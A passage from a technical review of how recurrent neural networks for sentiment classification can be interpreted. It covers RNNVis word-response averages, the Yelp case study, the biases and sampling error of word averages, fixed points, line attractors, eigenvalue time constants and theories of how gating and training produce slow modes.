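Ming and colleagues built the expected response into an interactive program called RNNVis. It describes each hidden unit by the words with the largest expected responses in that unit, whether positive or negative. However, nearly every word moves nearly every unit, so separate lists for hundreds of units would be hard to take in. RNNVis therefore arranges the expected responses in a table, with one row per word and one column per unit, and groups the rows and columns at the same time (a method known as co-clustering). On the screen, each group of words is a word cloud and each group of units is a block of squares. A line joins a word group $W$ to a unit group $H$, and its width shows the strength of their average response:

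$$e(W, H) = \frac{1}{|W|\,|H|} \sum_{w \in W} \sum_{j \in H} s(x_w)_j$$

The user can also select a word and see how much its displacements vary. For each unit, RNNVis plots the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and the range from the 9th to the 91st. In an LSTM with 600 cells per layer, trained to predict the next word of a text, "he" and "she" had similar profiles and "for" had a very different one. In an LSTM with 200 cells, one word group contained prepositions such as "with" and "by", and another contained "would", "could" and "should", although the network was not trained to recognise parts of speech.

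Ming and colleagues also compared architectures. The vanilla RNN had stronger average responses than the LSTM, and its displacements for the word "offer" were more scattered. They suggested that the LSTM remembers for longer because it updates its memory less. The comparison is a little unfair because it uses the vanilla network's hidden state but the LSTM's cell state, which has a different scale. They also found that the range of the GRU's displacements was closer to the LSTM's, and suggested this might explain why GRUs and LSTMs perform similarly. Their own results do not fit that explanation, since with the same number of layers and units, the GRU's test perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 116.4, much closer to the vanilla network's 119.9 than to the LSTM's 93.5.

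### The Yelp case study

For sentiment, Ming and colleagues used 20,000 Yelp reviews of under 100 words each. They labeled one- and two-star reviews negative and four- and five-star reviews positive, and left out three-star reviews. They trained a single-layer GRU with 50 units on 80% of the reviews. It correctly classified 89.5% of the validation reviews and 88.6% of the test reviews.

A language-processing expert who co-authored the paper set RNNVis to form two groups. The negative word group included "never" and "not", and the positive one included "love", "awesome" and "helpful". Each had a matching group of units whose values rose in response to its words. If a unit's value rose for one sentiment, it generally fell for the other.

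The expert noticed that "bad" and "worst" were missing from the display, although both words occurred in the reviews. This led to a check of the data, which contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. The team then balanced the classes by repeating negative reviews and trained a new GRU. The new display included "rude", "worst" and "bad" among the negative words and "excellent", "delicious" and "great" among the positive ones. The responses to "worst" and "excellent" were almost exact opposites, unit by unit.

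| | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three positive reviews per negative review | 89.5% | 88.6% |
| After balancing | 91.52% | 91.91% |

On 2,000 test reviews, errors would fall from about 228 to about 162, which is too large a drop to be chance if both networks were tested on the same reviews. Ming and colleagues do not report whether they also balanced the validation and test sets. If they did, the two rows were measured on different mixtures of reviews. If they repeated the negative reviews before splitting the data, some test reviews would also have been in the training set, and the accuracy in the second row would be too high.

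Later work supports the finding that imbalance distorts hidden states. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that sort users' requests by purpose. On a balanced dataset, the hidden states formed a distinct cluster for each purpose, but on an unbalanced one, the clusters for rare purposes were degraded. The Yelp comparison isolates the effect of balance better, because its networks learned from the same reviews in different proportions, while these two datasets also differ in other ways. Aitken and colleagues also had to balance a set of emotion-labelled comments before their networks behaved like ones trained on artificial data.

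Ming and colleagues then interviewed four outside experts (two machine-learning researchers and two graduate students). After a demonstration, each explored the two Yelp GRUs and guessed which was more accurate. All four were right, and they could explain that the second network captured more of the obvious negative words. Four people guessing at random would all be right one time in sixteen, so this is mild evidence that the display helps. One of the researchers at first mistook the blocks of units for separate layers. The study had no comparison group using simpler tools. Counting the labels would have revealed the imbalance immediately, but the averages were useful because they gave someone a reason to look for it.

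The case study also included the word "though" in two sentences. One praised a restaurant's food and then, after "though", complained about its staff. The other had the same halves in the opposite order. "Though" moved the GRU much further towards the negative side in the first sentence than in the second. Ming and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to treat the word differently depending on context.

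Forgetting alone could produce the same pattern, because it gives a neutral word a raw difference with the opposite sign to the sentiment before it. "Though" follows praise in the first sentence and a complaint in the second, so its raw difference would be more negative in the first even if a leaky network had learned nothing about the word. Comparing the word-driven displacements would distinguish the two explanations.

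### Subtracting the average state at each position

A word's average displacement also depends on where the word tends to occur. Reviews often open with "I" or "My", and the hidden state moves away from its starting point over the first few words. In Maheswaranathan and Sussillo's GRU, that starting point was far from the region where the network keeps its running total. The average for a word that often comes first will therefore include some of this initial movement, whatever the word means.

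Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, use a version of the average that removes effects of position. An encoder-decoder has one part that reads an input sequence and another that produces an output sequence, such as a translation. They first compute $\mu_t$, the average hidden state at position $t$ over all the test sequences that are long enough to have one. They subtract it from every state and then average by word:

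$$\chi(x) = \frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t\,:\,x_t = x} (h_t - \mu_t)$$

Each state is then the sum of a part that depends only on position, a part that depends only on the current word, and a remainder:

$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi(x_t) + \text{remainder}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the sequences share at a given position, including the initial movement and any internal count of the words read so far. The size of this shared part depends on the task. Aitken and colleagues tested networks with attention, which lets the decoder draw on all the encoder's states instead of just the last one. In an artificial command language, where "run twice" becomes "RUN RUN", they measured how much the states following a given word varied. Subtracting $\mu_t$ cut this variance by 90% in a recurrent network with attention and by 95% in one with attention but no recurrence. For English-to-French translation, the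 reductions were only 8% and 25%, respectively.

The method gave them little insight into a recurrent network without attention. Such a network must store all its information about the earlier words in its current state, and neither $\mu_t$ nor $\chi$ includes that information. The same problem applies to the sentiment networks in this report, since the state after "table" holds the evidence from the whole review so far.

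Note that this version averages states, while the expected response averages changes in the state. The difference matters a great deal for a running total. In the one-unit network, the state after a word of value $x$ is $0.9\,h_{t-1} + x$, so the two averages are:

$$E(h_t \mid x) = x + 0.9\,E(h_{t-1} \mid x) \qquad\qquad E(\Delta h_t \mid x) = x - 0.1\,E(h_{t-1} \mid x)$$

The earlier text distorts the average state nine times as much as the average displacement, and in the opposite direction.

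We could apply the same correction to displacements by subtracting the average displacement at each position. In the one-unit network, this leaves

$$(x_t - \bar x_t) - 0.1\,(h_{t-1} - \mu_{t-1})$$

where $\bar x_t$ is the average value of the words at position $t$. The correction removes the forgetting that an average review undergoes at that point. It leaves the forgetting that occurs because this particular review is more positive or negative than average. In a balanced collection, the positive and negative totals roughly cancel in $\mu_{t-1}$, so the correction does little about the effects of sentiment. It also makes every score relative to the average word at that position. Finally, only long texts contribute to the averages for late positions. This hardly matters for Aitken and colleagues, whose input sequences had at most about 20 words, but the few reviews that reach a 400th word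 may be unlike the rest.

### Bias from the surrounding text

The second of the two averages above, $x - 0.1\,E(h_{t-1} \mid x)$, equals the word's true value only if the total before the word is zero on average. Most sentiment words don't meet this condition, because positive words occur mainly in positive reviews. Suppose "delicious" has a value of +1 and the total before it averages +3. Its average displacement is then 0.7. If "bland" has a value of −1 and follows totals that average −3, it gets −0.7, so both words look weaker than they are. If "thanks" has a value of 0 but mostly follows praise, with totals that average +3, it gets −0.3 and looks mildly negative.

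Averaging over more texts does not remove this error, because the average for "delicious" converges to 0.7. As with single raw differences, the error is small when the total fades slowly. If the network kept 99.9% of its total at each word, the average for "delicious" would be 0.997.

One way to detect the bias is to compute a word's average displacement separately for positive and negative reviews. If the total before "delicious" averages +3 in positive reviews and −3 in negative ones, the word's average displacement will be 0.7 in the positive reviews and 1.3 in the negative ones. A gap like this shows that the word's displacement depends on the earlier text, but it doesn't explain why.

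In the one-unit network, the word-driven displacement is always $x$, so averaging word-driven displacements instead of raw differences removes the bias completely. In a gated network, this averaging removes only the drift. The gates still make the effect of "delicious" depend on the network's state just before it reads the word, and the average still gives most weight to the states that usually come before the word.

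### Uses that point in different directions

Suppose that a word raises the logit by 1.0 in 80 of its uses and lowers it by 0.6 in the other 20, which follow "not". Its average effect is

$$0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.2 \times (-0.6) = 0.68$$

although it never has an effect of 0.68 in any of its 100 uses. If the uses were evenly split between +1 and −1, the average would be zero, and the word would look as neutral as "table".

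The standard deviation gives some warning. In the 80/20 example it is 0.64, nearly as large as the average, but a single broad cluster of effects could have the same standard deviation. Percentiles can also mislead. A band covering the middle half of the uses would shrink to a single point at 1.0, because only the lowest 20% are negative. The wider band in RNNVis, from the 9th to the 91st percentile, would stretch from −0.6 to 1.0 and so include the negative uses, but it would exclude them if only 8 of the 100 uses followed "not". It is safer to plot every displacement, as Aitken and colleagues did in their study of text classification. They found that a word's displacements were fairly uniform in networks that sort news by topic, but "highly varied" in networks trained on an artificial rating task with just the words "good", "bad" and "neutral".

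Another option is to compare whole distributions. Shen, Wu and colleagues did this in *Visual Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Network on Multi-dimensional Time-series Forecast* (2020), for networks that forecast air pollution in Hong Kong from hourly measurements. They divided each input, such as wind speed, into ranges and compared the distributions of a hidden unit's values between ranges. This can detect a difference even when the mean is unchanged. However, it does not isolate the effect of one input. If strong winds usually come with low humidity, a unit that responds only to humidity will also appear to respond to wind.

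It also matters whether we average factors or their logarithms. Murdoch and Szlam's phrase scores average multiplicative contributions, so a few large values can dominate the score. If a phrase has a factor of 1 in 99 uses and a factor of 100 in one use, the mean factor is 1.99, and the phrase seems to double the evidence for its class. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 1.05. Displacements add up to the logit, so they are already on a logarithmic scale, and a single extreme use has less influence on their average.

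To find out how much the averages leave out across a whole vocabulary, we can split the variance of the effects on the logit into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(w \cdot \Delta h) = \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(w \cdot s(x)\big)}_{\text{between words}} + \underbrace{E\big(\text{Var}(w \cdot \Delta h \mid x)\big)}_{\text{within words}}$$

In a pure bag-of-words model, the second part would be zero. The larger its share, the less well a table of word averages describes what the network does in any particular sentence. The averages should come from different texts than the ones used for this test, since a word seen only once is its own average and would appear to have no variation. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) includes a check of this kind for networks that repeat a sequence a set number of times. It centres the hidden states within each repetition, then predicts each repetition from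 the average path of the others, which recovers 0.872 of the variation.

### Rare words and sampling error

An average from a limited number of uses also has a random error. If the uses are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. For the word with a standard deviation of 0.64:

| Number of uses | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 |
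| 25 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.064 |
| 4,096 | 0.01 |

Few words in a vocabulary are common enough for the lower rows. The test set in the Yelp case study had 2,000 reviews, each under 100 words, so it had fewer than 200,000 words. A word that makes up one in every 50,000 would occur about four times at most. Including the training reviews would add occurrences, but the network was fitted to those reviews and may respond to them in unusual ways.

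Rare words are a particular problem when a researcher ranks words by the size of their averages. Suppose 10,000 words have no real effect, each occurs four times, and their displacements have a standard deviation of 0.64. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 120 of these words will have averages above 0.8 or below −0.8 by chance, and will rank above the genuinely positive word at 0.68. A list of the words with the strongest responses therefore needs a minimum number of occurrences per word. Restricting the vocabulary has a similar effect. Aitken and colleagues kept only the most common entries, and Maheswaranathan and Sussillo limited their search for modifier words such as "not" to the 10,000 most common words.

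The uses of a word are often not independent, either. An angry reviewer may write "horrible" four times, and all four displacements will start from similarly negative states. If 100 uses come from 25 reviews with four uses each, and the displacements within a review have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 uses carry only as much information as 40 independent ones. The standard error is then 0.10 instead of 0.064. Resampling whole reviews rather than single words gives a realistic estimate of the standard error.

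A small standard error does not rule out bias. With enough reviews, the average for "delicious" in the leaky network could be 0.700 with a standard error of 0.001 and still be 0.3 below the word's true value. More measurements also can't make up for a lack of training. If the network saw a word only a few times during training, we could measure its response to the word precisely, but we would find only that it had learned little about the word.

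### Averaging over a group of words

Some published averages combine many words rather than many uses of one word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues selected 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words and placed their Yelp LSTM at a fixed point. They used the input Jacobian to estimate how far each word would move the running total from there, and averaged the estimates within each group. They repeated this at each of about 500 fixed points. The calculation uses no reviews once the fixed points have been found, so it avoids the bias from surrounding text and works equally well for rare words. But it describes the network only near those points, and its group averages can hide differences between individual words. If 90 words in a group each had an effect of +0.5 and the other 10 had an effect of −0.5, the group average would be +0.4.

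Each line in RNNVis averages over a group of words and a group of units, so the responses of different units can also cancel. In the 200-cell LSTM, Ming and colleagues found two cells that both responded strongly to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but with opposite signs. If the program placed both cells in one group, their responses would largely cancel, and the line from those verbs to the group would be thin or missing.

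A group average also depends on how much weight each word gets. Suppose "good" occurs 900 times with an average effect of 0.3, and "exquisite" occurs 10 times with an average effect of 1.2. Counting each word once gives a group average of 0.75, which describes the network's vocabulary. Pooling all 910 uses gives 0.31, which reflects how often each word appears in the reviews the network processes.

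## How displacements add up along a line

The first word of a review affects the verdict only if its displacement persists through all the later words. The one-unit network above keeps 90% of its total at each word, so almost none of the first word's displacement remains by the end of a 175-word review. A network that uses the whole review must lose far less of its total at each word. To find out how a trained network does this, researchers look for states in which it stays at rest, then work out what happens when a word pushes it away from one of them.

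### States where the network stays at rest

In symbols, a fixed point is a state $h^*$ with

$$h^* = F(h^*, 0)$$

A network with a single fixed point that attracted all other states would return to it during any long run of neutral words and lose its total. To store a total indefinitely, the network needs a separate fixed point for each value the total can take.

Nobody can solve this equation by hand for a network with hundreds of units and several gates. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, replaced it with a numerical search. The version for sentiment networks minimises the average squared change per unit:

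$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0) \rVert^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of units. The program starts from a state that the network visited while reading real text. It holds the weights fixed and adjusts the state step by step to reduce $q$. If $q$ reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. If the search gets stuck at a small positive value, the state is a "slow point", where the network may change so little that the point works like a fixed point for the length of a text. The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), applied the method to three trained networks: a three-bit memory, a generator of sine waves, and a network that averages its two latest inputs. In each case, the fixed and slow points were enough to infer how the network worked.

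Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran this search on twelve sentiment networks, the best of each of their four architectures on each of their three datasets. They accepted any state with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, where a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per word. They found about 500 such points per network, and other thresholds gave similar results.

These fixed points are only approximate. For example, a one-unit network that keeps 99.9% of its total at each word has one true fixed point, at zero. But every state between −0.1 and 0.1 passes the test, because even a state of 0.1 changes by only 0.0001. The 500 points are therefore best understood as samples from a region where the network moves very slowly, and their number probably reflects how many searches the researchers ran.

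In the Yelp LSTM, the fixed points lay along a slightly curved line. The principal components that captured most of the variance in the hidden states also captured most of the variance in the fixed points, although the researchers had fitted them only to the hidden states. The researchers checked the line in the full hidden-state space with locally linear embedding, a method that recovers the shape of a curve from points scattered along it. The method gave each fixed point a position between −1 and 1, which matched its place in the flat plot. The line also pointed in nearly the same direction as the readout vector, so moving along the line changes the logit.

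In a simpler test that required no search, the researchers started the LSTM from randomly chosen states that had occurred in test reviews and gave it only zeros as input. The changes in its state became small within a few steps, and were often small from the start. The network is therefore usually close to a resting state while it reads.

### Line attractors

A line attractor is a line of fixed points to which nearby states return. It works like a level gutter holding a ball. If we push the ball up the side, it rolls back to the bottom, but if we push it along the gutter, it stays where we leave it. The ball's position along the gutter can store a number, and later pushes add to that number. A push along the line neither fades nor grows, a property called marginal stability.

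The idea comes from research on eye movements. To keep the eyes on one spot, the brain has to hold a steady signal of their position. Seung (1996), in *How the brain keeps the eyes still*, studied the network in the brainstem and cerebellum that maintains this signal and proposed that its persistent patterns of activity form an attractive line of fixed points. He argued that both linear and nonlinear networks could learn such a line by precisely tuning their positive feedback. The signal fades if the feedback is too weak and grows if it is too strong.

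Neuroscientists have since proposed similar mechanisms for the sense of direction, working memory and decisions based on accumulating evidence. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez et al., 2024) lists many of these proposals, along with recent reports of line attractors in the hypothalamus for aggression and other internal states. A reviewer of the sentiment study called the line attractor perhaps the simplest model of evidence accumulation, and considered its appearance in a pure machine-learning task an important result.

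### The effect of a word several steps later

Finding a line of fixed points doesn't tell us what a particular word does to the state. For that, researchers linearise the network: they replace the update near a fixed point with its best linear approximation. Let $d_t = h_t - h^*$ be the distance and direction of the state from the fixed point. Then

$$d_t \approx J^{\text{rec}} d_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}} x_t \qquad \text{where} \qquad J^{\text{rec}}_{ij} = \frac{\partial F_i}{\partial h_j}$$

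The input Jacobian $J^{\text{inp}}$ gives the immediate effect of the word. The recurrent Jacobian $J^{\text{rec}}$ gives how a small difference in the old state carries over into the new one. Both are taken at the fixed point with zero input.

If the network starts at the fixed point, applying this rule repeatedly gives

$$d_T \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(J^{\text{rec}}\big)^{T-t} J^{\text{inp}} x_t$$

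A word with $k$ words after it therefore contributes $(J^{\text{rec}})^k J^{\text{inp}} x$ to the final state. In the leaky one-unit network, $J^{\text{rec}}$ is 0.9, and the formula gives the shares after forgetting. In the linear approximation, each word's contribution is independent of the other words.

It's hard to see what raising a large matrix to the power $k$ does, but eigenvectors make it simple. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the factor is its eigenvalue, $\lambda$. After $k$ steps, the factor is $\lambda^k$. For a typical matrix, we can write any displacement as a sum of eigenvectors and follow each part separately:

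$$\big(J^{\text{rec}}\big)^k J^{\text{inp}} x = \sum_{a=1}^{N} \lambda_a^k \; r_a \,\big(\ell_a \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x\big)$$

Each term is a "mode" of the network. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the word's displacement enters the mode, and the eigenvalue determines how much of that is left after $k$ words. The right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it.

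The left and right eigenvectors of a mode can point in quite different directions. Take a network with two units and this recurrent Jacobian:

$$J^{\text{rec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

One mode has an eigenvalue of 1, so the network never forgets what enters it. Its right eigenvector is (1, 0) and its left eigenvector is (1, 1). The other mode has an eigenvalue of 0.5 and loses half its contents at each word. Suppose three words produce the displacements below, and only neutral words follow:

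| Displacement | Dot product with (1, 1) | One word later | Two words later | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) | (1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0, 0) |

The displacement (0, 1) affects only the second unit at first, but the network gradually transfers it to the first unit and keeps it there. The displacement (1, −1) starts with an equally large effect on the first unit, but then decays.

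The immediate change in the logit can misrepresent what a word contributes to the verdict. If the readout vector in this example is (1, 0), a word that produces the displacement (0, 1) has no immediate effect on the logit but eventually raises it by 1. A word that produces (1, −1) raises the logit by 1 at once but has no lasting effect. The dot product of the displacement with the left eigenvector of the slow mode is a better guide to the word's contribution.

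In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) call the left eigenvector of the slowest mode the "selection vector" and the right one the "choice axis". They follow a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex by Mante and colleagues, in which a network had to add up evidence about either the motion or the colour of moving dots and ignore the other. In such a network, the selection vector points along the relevant input and is nearly at right angles to the irrelevant one, so almost none of the irrelevant evidence enters the total.

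### How long a mode lasts

Eigenvalues close to 1 are hard to compare by eye, so researchers convert them into time constants. To find the time constant $\tau$ of a mode, write its decay as an exponential and solve:

$$\lambda^k = e^{-k/\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln \lambda = -\frac{1}{\tau} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau = \frac{1}{|\ln |\lambda||}$$

After $\tau$ words, the mode has decayed to $e^{-1}$ (about 37%) of its original size. For eigenvalues just below 1, the time constant $\tau$ is roughly $1/(1-\lambda)$, so a mode that shrinks by a thousandth per word has a time constant of about a thousand words.

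| Eigenvalue | Time constant | Left after 50 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 words | 0.5% | almost nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 words | 61% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 words | 95% | 84% |
| 1.001 | 1,000 words | 105% | 119% |

Over an average Yelp review, the network keeps most of an early word's effect with an eigenvalue of 0.999 but loses most of it with 0.99. The last row shows a weakness of the time constant. Its formula uses absolute values, so a slowly growing mode has the same time constant as a slowly fading one. The formula also ignores rotation. A mode with an eigenvalue of −1 never fades, but it changes sign at every word, so it can't serve as a simple running total.

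### What the sentiment networks do

Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed all the eigenvalues at each fixed point of the Yelp LSTM. Almost all the modes were stable, and only a few had eigenvalues close to 1 in magnitude. The slowest mode had a time constant of around 1,000 words, and the next two had time constants of around 100. In an average review, the slowest mode can therefore retain information from the opening words until the end with little decay. The next two lose most of that information but can hold information from the last few dozen words.

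They then tested whether sentiment words affect the slowest mode by computing $\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x$, the component of each word's displacement in that mode, for their groups of positive, negative and neutral words. The averages for positive and negative words had opposite signs, and the average for neutral words was close to zero. This held at fixed points all along the line. If it had held only in the middle, the network would have stopped accumulating evidence as soon as a review became clearly positive or negative.

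The network stores this amount as the state's position along the line of fixed points. The right eigenvector of the slowest mode pointed along this line. A comparison with random vectors confirmed that the match was far too close to be chance, since two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. A sentiment word therefore pushes the state along the line to a neighbouring fixed point, where it stays until the next informative word.

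Putting these results together, the effect of one word on the final logit is approximately

$$\lambda_1^k \;(w \cdot r_1)\;(\ell_1 \cdot J^{\text{inp}} x)$$

Because $\lambda_1$ is about 0.999, the first factor stays between 0.84 and 1 throughout an average review. The second depends only on how well the storage direction matches the readout vector, so it is the same for every word. Only the third depends on the word. Near any one fixed point, the LSTM is therefore almost a bag-of-words model, with a fixed weight for each word. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that in nearly all cases, the networks' key activity was "simply counting the number of positive and negative words used".

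The other networks, including those trained on IMDB and the Stanford sentences, gave similar results. This is consistent with *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, which reports that networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. The clear exception was the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp, whose hidden states showed an unstable oscillation. Its accuracy was still within half a point of word counting, so a network can evidently do well on this task without settling onto a line. There may be other exceptions, because the researchers analysed only the best network of each type and did not report how much the results varied between training runs.

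### Objections from the reviewers

In the most detailed published review of the NeurIPS paper by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, the reviewer argued that the networks varied more than the summary suggested. Time constants and linearisation errors differed along the line, and the gap between positive and negative words differed between networks. The reviewer suggested using this variation to find out what makes a network accurate, for example by checking whether evidence builds up faster where the state drifts more.

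The reviewer also noticed that on the Stanford sentences, the LSTM and the vanilla RNN seemed to rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by the size of their word projections. These results need not conflict. A word's effect on the logit is its projection multiplied by $w \cdot r_1$, so a network with small projections can compensate with a larger readout vector. Projection sizes are therefore directly comparable only within one network.

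Another question was whether the average of all words, or of only the neutral words, would represent "no input" better than zero. The published paper reports that using the average of all words gives the same results. It doesn't report a test with only neutral words, whose average would be closer to what the network receives between sentiment words.

The most important objection was about word order. The paper mentioned pairs of words such as "not bad" but did not analyse them, and the reviewer asked to see at least how that phrase changes the state. Counting words can't explain why the gated networks outperformed word counting on Yelp. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged this and suspected that the networks had another mechanism for negation. A study the following year examined modifier words such as "not".

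### Where the linear approximation fails

When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the linear version of their LSTM on whole reviews, the errors from each step built up, and it classified the reviews much less accurately than the LSTM did. Yet a linear network they trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. They inferred that a linear network is powerful enough for most of the task, and that the linear version was less accurate because of the approximation's errors.

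A line attractor is especially sensitive to such errors because an error along the line stays in the total, as evidence would, while an error at right angles to it soon fades. If the approximation adds an extra 0.01 to the logit at every word, the error after 175 words is 1.75, enough to change the prediction from negative to positive when the correct logit is −1.

Another difficulty, according to Smith and colleagues, is that the search produces a set of fixed points but no rule for which one to use at a given moment. Researchers usually choose the nearest. Smith and colleagues instead train the network together with a linear version of itself and a second, smaller network that picks the point around which to linearise. Extra terms in the training objective penalise differences between the network and its linear version. On a three-bit memory task and a task of adding up one of two noisy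 signals, the linear version ran through entire trials with much less error than the standard method made when predicting one step at a time.

The signal-adding network used a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, and all its other modes decayed quickly. It is a clean example of a line attractor in which the linear description carries out the computation. However, this kind of training can change the network. In the memory task, it arranged the fixed points differently from those in an ordinary GRU. The results therefore can't show how accurately a linear description could reproduce a sentiment network already trained in the usual way.

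The mathematical justification for using a linear approximation also has a gap. The Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees that a system behaves like its linear version close to a fixed point, but only if no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1. An ideal line attractor has an eigenvalue of 1, so the theorem doesn't apply. For example, the rule $h_t = h_{t-1} - h_{t-1}^3$ has an eigenvalue of 1 at zero. Its linear version never moves, but under the full rule a state of 0.5 falls to 0.375 in one step. Smith and colleagues note that this gap has not seemed to cause major problems in practice.

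### Why gated networks have slow modes

The 2019 study described the slow modes but did not explain where they come from. They arise partly from the GRU's update gate. When a unit's gate is at 1, the unit copies its old value, so a small change in the old value produces an equal change in the new one, which means an eigenvalue of 1. Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020), in *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, worked out the consequences for large networks with random weights. As the update gates become more like on-off switches, more eigenvalues gather near 1. In the limiting case without biases, half the gates are fully open at any time, and half the eigenvalues are exactly 1. The forget gate has a similar effect in an LSTM. Can and colleagues connect their result directly to the line attractors in the sentiment networks.

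A mode that never fades is useful only if activity in the rest of the network settles. Large random networks tend to be chaotic, and without gates they are marginally stable only at one exact connection strength. *Emergence of memory manifolds* (Can and Krishnamurthy, 2021) describes how gates remove the need for this tuning. At any moment, the gates freeze about half the units. The frozen units act as a constant input to the others, and if this input is strong enough, it brings them to rest too. Because the frozen units can hold a continuous range of values, the network has a continuous set of resting states. In the paper's model, this works for any connection strength from 1 to about 3.27.

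*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2020) shows such a network adding up an input. The network received a signal lasting ten times the natural response time of a single neuron. If the signal pointed along a slow mode, the network retained a trace of it long after it ended, and stronger signals left larger traces. Traces of signals in other directions soon vanished. Even the retained traces are eventually lost, because the network is still slightly unstable and its state drifts away.

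These theories explain why gated networks readily develop slow modes, but they predict far too many. A random GRU with 256 units and switch-like gates could store information along about 128 directions, none with any particular connection to sentiment. The trained LSTM has a few slow modes, and the slowest is aligned with the readout vector. Gates also can't be the whole explanation, because the vanilla networks trained on IMDB and the Stanford sentences had line attractors too.

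### How training produces a single line

Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, followed the formation of a slow mode from the beginning of training. Their network has no gates and is completely linear. It receives random noise and has to output a running total in which old inputs fade at a specified rate. When the initial weights are small, training has two phases:

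1. The vector that brings in the input and the vector that reads out the answer grow until they point in the same direction. The recurrent weights start to strengthen that direction too.
2. One eigenvalue breaks away from the rest and rises until the total fades at the required rate.

Little seems to happen for a long time, and then the error drops suddenly. Bordelon and colleagues call the result a "detuned line attractor", a line along which the state still drifts slightly, at a rate the task determines. This fits the sentiment networks, where a time constant of 1,000 words is more than long enough for reviews of about 175 words. But these networks are nonlinear and take in thousands of different words instead of a single signal, so the theory applies to them only by analogy.

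A network can also remember a number without a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that receive a number and must reproduce it after a fixed delay. When the weights must be as small as possible and the delay is not very short, the best solution is a single mode that barely fades, with the input, storage direction and readout all aligned. When the goal is instead to use as little activity as possible, the best networks pass the number along a chain of directions, amplifying it so that it reaches the readout just in time.

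Ordinary training favours small weights, and Qian and Pehlevan show that it leads to the single slow mode. The task probably matters too. A chain works only if the answer is due at a known time, whereas a sentiment network must be ready whenever the review ends. Their work also shows that PCA can mislead, because the directions with the most variance in the low-activity networks were not the ones with the most influence on the output. In the sentiment networks, the evidence that the line matters is its alignment with the readout vector, since the variance along it would not have been enough.

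### How exact the line has to be

An ideal line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 at every point, so almost any change in the weights, however small, will destroy it. In one of Ságodi and colleagues' examples, a small change leaves either a single stable fixed point or two stable ones with an unstable one between them. On a line that stores sentiment, a single stable point would make every total drift slowly towards the same value, while two stable points would make totals drift apart, towards one of two values.

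Ságodi and colleagues show that this fragility matters less than it seems. They apply a theorem about "slow manifolds", which holds as long as states return to the original line or ring much faster than they move along it. After a small enough change, a nearby line or ring still exists and still attracts the states around it, but states now move slowly along it. They also prove that the average error after $t$ steps is at most $t$ times the greatest speed along the manifold. By the same reasoning, if a typical unit in the sentiment networks changes by less than 0.0001 per word everywhere along the line of fixed points, it will drift by less than 0.0175 over 175 neutral words.

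Ságodi and colleagues tested whether training leads to such approximate attractors by training vanilla RNNs, GRUs and LSTMs to remember an angle. The networks they examined had a slow ring of states, as the theory would suggest, but the ring was not a true continuous attractor. It usually contained a limited number of stable fixed points, with unstable ones between them. Their training method added noise to the hidden states, which pushes a network towards attracting solutions, so the result may not hold for every training method.

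*Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes networks that model the fruit fly's sense of direction, with connections that follow wiring maps of real fly brains. Of 40 networks, 36 learned to hold a heading, with errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 steps. The typical eigenvalue of their slowest mode was between 0.998 and 1.014, depending on the wiring map and the version of the model. Silencing one type of neuron without retraining, a much bigger change than the small ones the theorem covers, destroyed the ring attractor in 26 of the 31 networks tested.

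An approximate attractor can also look perfect until the texts get longer. One of Ságodi and colleagues' tasks lasted 256 steps, and networks that performed equally well on it differed widely when they ran for longer. Those with more fixed points on the ring made smaller long-run errors. A sentiment network with a slowest eigenvalue of 0.999 has a similar limit. It keeps 84% of the first word's effect over 175 words, but would keep only about 14% over a 2,000-word review.

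## Reading average displacements as word meanings

The Yelp LSTM loses so little of its running total that a word's average displacement looks like a fixed score for that word. Whether this score can be treated as the meaning the network has learned depends on what it measures and what else could produce it.

### Evidence as a ratio of frequencies

A word is evidence for a label if it is more frequent in texts with that label than in other texts. Suppose "delicious" makes up 4 in every 10,000 words of positive reviews and 1 in every 10,000 words of negative ones. Each occurrence should then multiply the odds that a review is positive by four. Bayes' rule gives the general form for a review with words $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

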